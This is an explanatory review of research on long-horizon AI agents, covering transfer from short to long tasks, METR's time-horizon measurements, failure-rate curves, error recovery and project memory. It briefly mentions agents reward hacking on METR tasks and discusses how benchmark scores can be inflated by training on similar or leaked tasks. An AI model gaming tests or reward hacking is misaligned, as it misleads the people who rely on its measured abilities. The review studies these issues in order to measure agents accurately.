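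*CrossEnv* reports a test closer to office work, with training tasks that needed at most 14 tool calls. The researchers tested the models on workflows that needed 16 to 18 calls and on others that needed 24 to 28. The 4B and 8B models improved on both sets from the first training stage to the last one tested. The 1.7B model got worse at the longer tasks late in training, so extra practice on short workflows can stop helping with long ones if the model is small enough.

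The score in this test is the average share of checks passed, which is a weaker measure than the share of tasks completed. An agent that passes seven out of ten checks on every task scores 70% without completing any of them. The researchers say the test doesn't establish that agents can reliably complete substantially longer workflows.

A long job can also consist of many tasks, with later ones depending on what the agent learned from earlier ones. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model on sequences of four tasks in a grid game. The agent uses four buttons to reach a goal without falling into a hole, but the direction each button moves it changes from one environment to the next. After each task, the agent writes itself a hint for the following ones. Training raised success on the first task of a sequence from 18% to 45%, and on the fourth from 28% to 76%.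 Success on the first task can't go much higher, because the agent can't know in advance what each button does. The gain on the fourth task shows that the agent learned to work this out and write it down.

Chen and colleagues report similar gains on harder maps and on sequences of eight tasks. They also trained a 27B model, partly on a navigation problem. The original model did worse on later tasks in that problem than on the first, and its own notes seemed to hinder it. The trained model's scores rose over the sequence.

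Their setup avoids most of the credit problem, since every task has its own reward and a sequence twice as long contains twice as many rewards. In early experiments on the grid game, training with a single combined reward for the whole sequence didn't work. Their result with separate rewards is good evidence that agents can learn to carry information forward, but it is less relevant to a three-week project whose outcome is unclear until the end.

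### Stopping too early and losing track

Training on short tasks can also teach habits that hurt performance on long ones. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained under a length limit earns reward only for answers that fit within it, so it learns to finish near the limit even when a problem needs more work. If the model does continue, it must build on a kind of text it never produced in training, and its reasoning tends to become repetitive. They say earlier methods could extend reasoning to about three or four times the training length before the improvement leveled off.

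Agents do stop too early. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested a 12B model on 62 tasks in copies of real websites. The agent could take up to 30 actions, and most tasks needed only about six. When it announced that it had finished, they prompted it to pause and think again. It changed its decision about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%. In one case, it had stopped after finding the right address, although the task was to change the address. Spending the same computation on longer thinking before each action raised the success rate by less than three percentage points.

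Shen and colleagues had not yet trained these agents with reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows early stopping but doesn't show that a training limit caused it. Longer practice also has drawbacks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on rollouts of different lengths, labeled 4K to 16K. The 16K agent was the best at recovering from trouble, but it also kept going when it should have stopped. On a simple web-scraping task, it often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting issue and broke the script while fixing it. On an easy text-editing task, it succeeded in three of eight attempts, compared with five of eight for the 8K agent, and took nearly twice as long. Eight attempts is very few, but the records of failed runs also suggest that the agent worked past the point where it should have stopped.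 Agents seem to learn when to stop from the length of the tasks they practice on.

The clearest failure to generalize from short tasks to longer ones comes from *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026). After learning four-step workflows by imitating correct examples, a 1.7B-parameter model completed all the four-step workflows it was tested on, but only 25% of the eight-step workflows and none of the 16-step ones.

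The model did badly on later steps even when every earlier step was correct, so compounding mistakes weren't the whole explanation. The researchers tested this by giving it an error-free history and asking only for the next action. On steps after the fourth, it was right 68.8% of the time in eight-step workflows and 50.4% of the time in 16-step ones. Four perfect steps followed by four at 68.8% would give a success rate of about 22%, close to the 25% observed. The researchers can't say whether the number of steps or the accumulating files and results caused the problem. In either case, a perfect score at the training length didn't predict performance at twice that length.

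Wu and colleagues get around the length limit by having the model work in rounds. In each round, it reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a short summary and discards the reasoning, then starts the next round from the summary. Each round looks much like the ones in training, however many rounds there are. With this method, a 4B model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 40% with a budget of 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000.

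### Twice the length and a hundred times the length

The studies measure length in different units, but the ratio of test length to training length allows a rough comparison.

| Study | Unit | Training | Test | Ratio | Result on the longer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, as summarized by WisPaper | Empty Sudoku cells | 20–30 | 45 | 1.5–2.3 | Model still solved puzzles |
| Motwani and colleagues | Linked math problems | 1–5 | 6–8 | 1.2–1.6 | Success rose from under 1% to 2–4% |
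| *CrossEnv* | Tool calls | up to 14 | 16–18 and 24–28 | 1.1–2 | 4B and 8B models passed more checks |
| Chen and colleagues | Tasks in a sequence | 4 | 8 | 2 | Gains similar to those in training |
| *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* | Workflow steps | 4 | 8 and 16 | 2 and 4 | Success fell from 100% to 25% and 0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Tokens | 16,000 | 512,000 | 32 | Accuracy rose from 40% to nearly 70% |

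The ratio of 32 isn't comparable to the others, because Wu and colleagues gave the model more room to work on the same competition problems, while in the other rows the task itself gets longer. Their model could also start over after a bad round, and it had practiced resuming problems partway through because training reused stored summaries. In the other rows, the evidence covers tasks about twice as long as those in training, plus a single test at four times the length, which failed.

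A month of human work is about 170 hours, which is between seven and eight doublings of a one-hour task. Human hours don't convert neatly into agent steps, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time at their training length and 81% at twice that length. One makes unrecoverable mistakes at a constant rate, so each doubling squares its success rate. The other catches most of its mistakes, and each doubling multiplies its success rate by 0.9.

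| Length relative to training | Constant mistakes | Mostly recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 81% |
| 4 | 66% | 73% |
| 128 | about 1 in 700,000 | 43% |

A test at double length can't distinguish these agents, and a test at four times the length would need several hundred tasks to do so with confidence. At 128 times the length, one agent is still useful and the other is useless. Positive results at double length show that an agent's skill isn't limited to the exact length it practiced, and that developers don't need a training task for every length they care about. However, they provide almost no evidence about which of these two curves a given agent follows.

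The toy tasks also get longer by repeating the same kinds of steps. A Sudoku board shows everything the agent has done so far, and the hundredth move requires the same reasoning as the tenth. A month-long software project includes work that an hour-long one may never require, such as abandoning a design after two weeks or remembering why someone rejected an alternative. In Motwani and colleagues' terms, $\sigma$ might be very low at these depths, and performance on short tasks would not reveal it.

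If agents can succeed at tasks twice as long as those they trained on, whatever the length, developers can lengthen the training tasks in stages. They could train on one-hour tasks, then on two-hour tasks, with each stage producing enough successes for the next. *KLong* (2026) takes a step in this direction by splitting very long rollouts into pieces for imitation, then gradually extending the time limit during reinforcement learning. Motwani and colleagues also found that a curriculum needs fewer long examples than short ones if developers use more computation, though it still needs some long ones. To reach month-long tasks by doubling, developers would eventually have to train on tasks that take a person two weeks, and build graders to check whether the agent did them properly.

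## Measuring agents by how long the task takes a person

The experiments on longer tasks measured length in Sudoku cells, linked problems or tool calls. METR's time horizon uses human working time instead. This puts a three-second question and a 30-hour software project on the same scale, so METR can compare agents whose horizons differ by a factor of thousands. The human times are the weak point, because METR has had to estimate most of the longest ones.

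### From tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 automatically graded tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take between one minute and about 30 hours. One of these, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes. The remaining seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each.

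METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to METR, the professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average but start each task without knowing the project. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's recorded length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half.

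Next, each agent attempts every task several times (six, in the procedure on METR's dashboard). METR checks the runs for reward hacking and counts each one as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve for each agent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the chance that an agent completes a task of human length $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

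The fit finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the agent's passes and fails. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The number $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight in the fit by the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine crossword tasks counts as three tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit on many random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

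Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, so $4^{1/\beta} = 5$ and $\beta = \ln 4 / \ln 5 \approx 0.86$. Doubling a task's length adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to $\ln t$, which lowers the log odds of success by $0.86 \times 0.69 \approx 0.6$ and so multiplies the odds by about 0.55.

| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|
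| One tenth | 88% |
| One fifth | 80% |
| One half | 64% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Double | 36% |
| Four times | 23% |
| Ten times | 12% |

Success rates decline gently as tasks get longer. An agent with a one-hour horizon should complete about one ten-hour task in eight, and fail about one six-minute task in eight. By the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about 17 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring one would require around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 99% at any length.

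A 50% success rate can be an average over tasks an agent always passes and tasks it always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. Of the sets of repeated attempts at a task, 83% were all passes or all fails, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Rerunning an agent on a task it has failed therefore helps less than its average success rate suggests.

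### Three versions of the measurement

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached around 50 minutes. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks in that study took people eight hours or less. METR therefore needed longer tasks to measure better agents.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also removed or corrected tasks that had confusing descriptions, faulty graders or easy reward hacks. On the revised suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two sets of models were not quite identical. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the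 new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

The third version came in November 2026 with METR's latest capability measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The doubling time is now about 3.6 months. At that rate a horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about sevenfold at a doubling time of 131 days and little more than threefold at seven months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the added tasks as more open-ended and, by METR's estimates, far longer than those in the original suite.

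These are horizons from the 228-task suite, with their 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h |

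The first five rows are from January. In March, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which was written after the fix. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, because the model passes so many of the longest tasks that the data barely show where its success rate falls to 50%. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its dashboard in May 2026, it warned that the task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

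### Which tasks people actually did

METR couldn't get a usable human time for every task. Sometimes nobody attempted it, and sometimes nobody finished. A researcher then estimated the length, in some cases after asking an expert. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29%, and they are concentrated at the long end. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with lengths from timed people. Combining that count with METR's figures gives this breakdown of the 228-task suite:

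| Human length | Tasks | Length from timed people |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 (by a separate method) |
| 1 minute to under 8 hours | 131 | 91 |
| 8 hours or more | 31 | 5 |

A horizon of 12 hours therefore depends heavily on how long METR's staff think certain tasks would take. METR compared estimates with measured human times on tasks that had both, and calculated that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 16 hours could easily take six hours or 40 hours. Even a time measured from one person's attempt can be off by a factor of three.

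Errors in METR's estimates of task length make the best agents' measured horizons too long. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths will include many that METR overestimated, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam include many who were lucky. METR's rough correction would shorten these horizons by about 30%, but anything from no change to a 60% reduction is plausible.

Counting only successful attempts, by contrast, makes tasks look shorter. If one contractor finishes in six hours and another gives up after ten, the recorded length is six. METR ignores failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took failures into account and got horizons 28% to 47% longer.

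The choice of person matters even more. On a small set of coding jobs from METR's software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR's horizons are in contractor hours, so a company that reads them as hours of its own experienced staff will greatly overestimate what agents can do.

### A firm trend and loose horizons

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis included the uncertainty in human times in its final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

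The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves because some errors in task length don't affect it. If every recorded length is twice the true one, every horizon is also twice as long as it should be. When METR corrects the mistake, all the points on a logarithmic chart move down by the same distance, so the slope stays the same. The slope changes only if the percentage error grows or shrinks with task length.

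Such an error would change the estimated doubling time only a little over a long period but a lot over a short one. Suppose that tasks of around 12 hours really take six, while the shorter lengths are right. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon would then have doubled 6.7 times instead of 7.7, making the doubling time 15% longer. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, it would have doubled 2.6 times instead of 3.6, making the doubling time almost 40% longer. METR credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with this worry about the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, though the public data can't settle this. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows.

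The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve, and a better agent can get a shorter horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the agent's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve can reach 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

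Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption. METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. They replaced it with

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$, and $f$ is a spline, a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. All the models share the same $f$. METR's assumption is that $f$ is a straight line.

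The curve fitted to 228 tasks and 26 models is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an agent than a three-minute one. A small improvement can therefore raise an agent's horizon from three minutes to 30, whereas going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement. The two increases look the same on METR's chart because both are tenfold.

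To check that the extra flexibility wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both this model and a more elaborate version that gives each task its own difficulty beat a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement was for AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch mostly affects how to interpret progress around the time of GPT-4 and doesn't make the latest horizons wrong.

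Their warning about longer tasks matters more for the transfer assumption. The curve could be flat or steep beyond 30 hours, where the 228-task suite has no data, and METR's straight line would not show which. Agents could go from day-long to month-long tasks quickly if it is flat, but if it is steep, the horizon could grow slowly even while agents improved as fast as before. The shape of the trend over time is also uncertain. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fits four trends to the same data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

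Outside software, human time can be a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time barely predicted success on video understanding, and a study by Mertens and colleagues with a similar result for a wide range of economically useful tasks. Even where human time does predict success, horizons can differ greatly between domains. METR found horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter. A 12-hour horizon on METR's suite is therefore very weak evidence of how an agent would handle 12 hours of clicking through an unfamiliar program.

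### When tests resemble training

Training on similar tasks can inflate an agent's pass rate, and better statistics can't fix that. Suppose a company builds 500 environments in which an agent makes numerical programs run faster. None of them copies a METR task, but several METR tasks involve the same kind of work. The agent's horizon rises, and people think it has improved at software work in general.

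*How to game the METR plot* argues that inflating a model's measured time horizon would have been easy in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. HCAST's published appendix describes each task, and several of these are cybersecurity contests. Training on similar contests would have raised a model's horizon, even if the company did not intend to game the test. One commenter replied that METR's conclusion also rests on six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets. This is good evidence for the long-run trend, but it doesn't do much to confirm the horizon of any one model.

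A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that difference comes from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR points out that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimization problems in general, so the difference probably comes from that strength rather than leaked answers.

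Leaks helped end the usefulness of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which agents fix real issues in open-source software. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the test had lost its value, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the graders that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so the total is hard to interpret. If a grader also accepts only solutions that match some unstated detail of the original fix, a model that remembers the fix will pass, while one that solves the problem independently will fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may then reflect better memory more than better engineering. Kwa and colleagues had used SWE-bench Verified in 2025 as an outside check on their trend and found an even shorter doubling time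 there, but that check now looks weaker because of these faults.

METR's choice of tasks can also bias the result, even if models haven't been trained on them. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. If its staff pick problems that current models happen to be especially bad at, the measured horizon will be too short at first and then rise quickly as developers fix those weaknesses. METR tries to make tasks equally fair to people and models but accepts that some selection bias may remain.

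Keeping tasks private prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but it doesn't stop companies from training on the same kind of work. METR's tasks therefore have to stay more realistic than the companies' own environments, which are improving. METR has begun to add work that no program can grade, such as designing a new evaluation. Companies will find such work harder to train on, but METR's researchers have to spend time scoring each result.

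## Why success falls as tasks get longer

METR's logistic curve describes how success falls with task length, but it doesn't explain why. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the simplest explanation. An agent that can do a day's work half the time will manage two days' work only a quarter of the time, because it has to get through both days without a fatal mistake.

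### A constant rate of failure

In Ord's model, an agent has the same small chance of ruining the task in every minute, counted in skilled human working time. If the failure rate is $\lambda$ per minute, the probability of getting through a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad h = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Success is 50% when $t = h$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom: every additional $h$ halves the chance of success, however far the agent has already got. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

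$$t_{80} = h \log_2 \frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.32h$$

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to what a constant failure rate predicts, given the noise in the data. The constant rate fit METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. We would also expect a constant failure rate if long tasks are chains of subtasks and failing any one subtask means failing the whole task.

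The two curves are hard to tell apart near the horizon but differ widely far beyond it. At ten times the horizon, the constant rate predicts a success rate of $2^{-10}$, or about 0.1%, while METR's curve predicts about 12%. Fifty tasks of that length would probably be enough to show which curve fits better, since METR's curve predicts about six successes and the constant rate predicts none. But for an agent with a 12-hour horizon, such as Opus 4.6, each task would have to be 120 hours long, and none of the 228 tasks in METR's suite was longer than 30 hours.

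Weaker agents have shorter horizons, so METR's existing tasks already extend far beyond them. Hamilton (2026) refitted the data for a range of models with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

With $k = 1$, this is Ord's model, in which the failure rate is constant. The rate falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

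| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | Constant rate | Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
| 100 times | effectively 0 | 0.002% | 2% |

The data don't favor either the Weibull or the logistic curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fit better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven, and METR also found little difference when it predicted results on task families left out of the fit. But the choice of curve greatly changes the predictions for long tasks. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, a month of human work is about ten horizons long. The agent should complete about one such task in eight under the logistic curve, one in 16 under the Weibull curve, and one in a thousand at a constant rate. The curves also differ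 on very reliable work, where Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic one.

### Hard tasks can imitate a falling failure rate

The curve Hamilton fitted can appear even when the failure rate stays constant within each task. The fit therefore doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work, for example because they have understood the problem by then.

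Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. Its overall success rate falls to 50% at about 2.6 hours. Ord's formula then predicts 0.1% success at 26 hours, but the true figure is 8%, because the agent still completes about one in six of the easy tasks at that length. Someone who saw only the overall curve would think the agent's failure rate had fallen.

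Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any logistic horizon curve with a slope $\beta$ of 1 or less could come entirely from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. METR's typical slope is about 0.86. The same curve is also compatible with failure rates that rise during every task. Measuring the curve more precisely with more data of the same kind therefore wouldn't show how failure rates change within tasks.

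Repeated attempts at the same task help show how the failure rate changes within a task, because the difficulty is the same each time. If the failure rate is constant within a task, four runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one run of a four-hour task. The horizon for succeeding four times out of four should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary one. An analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites found that it was only about 2.4 times shorter on average. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to $k \approx 1.6$, which means that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of what Hamilton's fit suggests.

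This calculation depends on strong assumptions, including that tasks of different lengths are equally difficult per hour, and that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than the same work done as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the second assumption with two open-weight reasoning models on artificial tasks whose steps a program could check. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions.

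The longer version also needed longer lists in the prompt, and these caused the largest part of the drop in accuracy, even though they added only 144 tokens for one of the models. When the lists stayed the same, asking for more steps made little difference to that model but still lowered the other's accuracy. So longer tasks can be harder from the first step, partly because there is more to read. To find out how an agent's failure rate changes during real work, researchers would need to run the same project at two lengths and compare the results at a shared checkpoint. METR's data don't allow this comparison because they contain each task at only one length.

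### Mistakes that agents repair and mistakes that spread

Ord's model also treats every mistake as fatal, but real agents recover from many of theirs. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors from agents doing desktop and web tasks, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help. One agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed a step later, and reopened the airline's site. They also report that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type. This may reflect learning within the task, but agents that recover once are also likely to be more capable or working on easier tasks. The study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, so current agents may well recover more often.

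*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* offers a simple way to see how much recovery matters. In the model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), each step has a probability $q$ of introducing an error. Once there is an error, each step has a probability $r$ of repairing it and a probability $b$ of turning it into a failure of the whole task. With $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$, an agent that starts without errors has these chances of avoiding failure:

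| Chance of repair per step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | effectively 0 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 77% | 7% |

Repair greatly improves the chance of success at 100 steps, but it doesn't change the shape of the curve. After the first few steps, even the agent that repairs half its errors at each step fails at a steady rate of about 0.26% per step, so its success rate still has a half-life, though a much longer one. The failure rate would keep falling only if the agent got better at the project while working on it.

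Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment in which models received the plan and the knowledge they needed, and only had to carry out the plan. They still made more mistakes when their context, the text a model can read at once, contained their own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues called this *self-conditioning*. Larger models were just as prone to it, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

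Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier mistakes can mislead models even on problems they initially answer with confidence. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem with no mistake in the conversation barely predicted its accuracy on the same problem when there was one (a rank correlation of 0.13). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the effect varies a lot between models. These correlations reflect which problems a mistake disrupts, but they don't measure how far average accuracy falls.

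According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), agents built on small models tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed, because the failed call is still in the context, where the model can copy it. Three attempts within one run are therefore less likely to produce a success than three fresh runs.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that deleting failed attempts from the agent's history can also backfire. Many earlier experiments inserted made-up mistakes into a model's history without a real environment, so they couldn't separate the effect of the record from the effect of the error's consequences. If an agent enters the wrong tax rate in a company's invoicing database, deleting that step from its history removes a bad example, but it also removes the agent's best clue that the database needs correcting. A harness that removes the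 record should also undo the change, which is impossible if the invoices have already gone out.

### The same subtasks, alone and inside a project

This suggests that an agent should do worse on a piece of work inside a long project than on the same piece by itself. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested this with 32 everyday projects collected from people with diverse backgrounds. The agents worked in a simulated world of 70 web applications and 194 services that keep track of earlier changes. Later stages of each project depend on decisions, calculations and files from earlier ones, and a project can take thousands of steps. Programs and rubrics check the final state of the world and the agent's files against an average of 195 criteria per project.

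The best model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a widely used one. No combination of model and harness completed any project.

The zero success rate on whole projects doesn't show that length caused any additional difficulty, because an agent has to complete every subtask to finish a project. If a project consisted of ten independent subtasks, an agent that completed 38.5% of subtasks would finish fewer than one project in 10,000. Even at 90% per subtask, it would finish only 35% of projects.

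In Chua's other comparison, agents attempted some of the subtasks both in isolation and within complete projects, with identical scoring criteria. They did substantially worse within the projects. Neither the difficulty of the subtasks nor the number an agent must get right can explain this gap.

Two explanations remain. An agent might start from a wrong figure produced in an earlier stage, so that even perfect work on the current subtask would fail. Or it might have the right inputs but use them badly after thousands of steps. Checks between stages would help with the first problem, and a fresh context for each stage might help with the second. Researchers could separate the two by correcting all earlier results before each subtask begins. The small model that learned four-step workflows had the second problem, since it made mistakes on later steps even with an error-free history. It would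 be useful to know whether the much stronger models in HandsOffBench do too.

### Remembering a project for weeks

Weeks of work also take more tokens than a model can read at once. If an agent uses 200,000 tokens to do six hours of human work, a month of work at the same rate would take about 5.7 million, more than five times what fits in a million-token context. The harness therefore has to drop old material or have the model summarize it.

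Each summary can lose something that seemed unimportant at the time. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping a particular fact, that fact has only a 55% chance of surviving 30 summaries. An instruction from the first week, such as never to reissue an invoice without asking the finance team, may not matter until the fourth week, and by then the agent may have lost it without any sign that something is missing.

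One alternative is to store the important facts outside the context. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a manager keeps a record of the task and writes a contract for each subtask, with a goal and criteria for accepting the result. An executor does the subtask in a fresh context, and an auditor checks the work so that only verified facts enter the record.

| Test | Model | Before | With LongHorizon-Harness |
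|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 34.3% |

These gains are large and required no change to the models' parameters. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better memory, since the harness also divides up the work and checks each piece. On the full OSWorld 2.0, the agent with the new harness still failed more than 90% of tasks.

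Better memory may also expose other weaknesses. In *Take It From Here*, Chen (2026) gave coding agents the full interaction history of a project, its current files and a new request. The agents had to work out which earlier requirements still applied and then make the requested changes. Averaged over six combinations of model and harness and 37 requests, they fully delivered the change only 4.95% of the time. Agents were bad at reconstructing the requirements, but supplying a correct statement of everything the finished project had to do raised success only to 8.11%. The software still built in 96.40% of cases and its older features still worked in 90.99%, but the tests of the requested change passed in only 9.01%.

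People who stay on a project get better at it, in ways that notes alone don't explain. Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers worked much faster than outside contractors, which suggests how much this familiarity can help. An agent's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so in each new session it resembles a contractor who has received a file of notes. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't easily build this familiarity during a project, because it needs many attempts at the same task, and a task such as moving a company to a new database happens only once.

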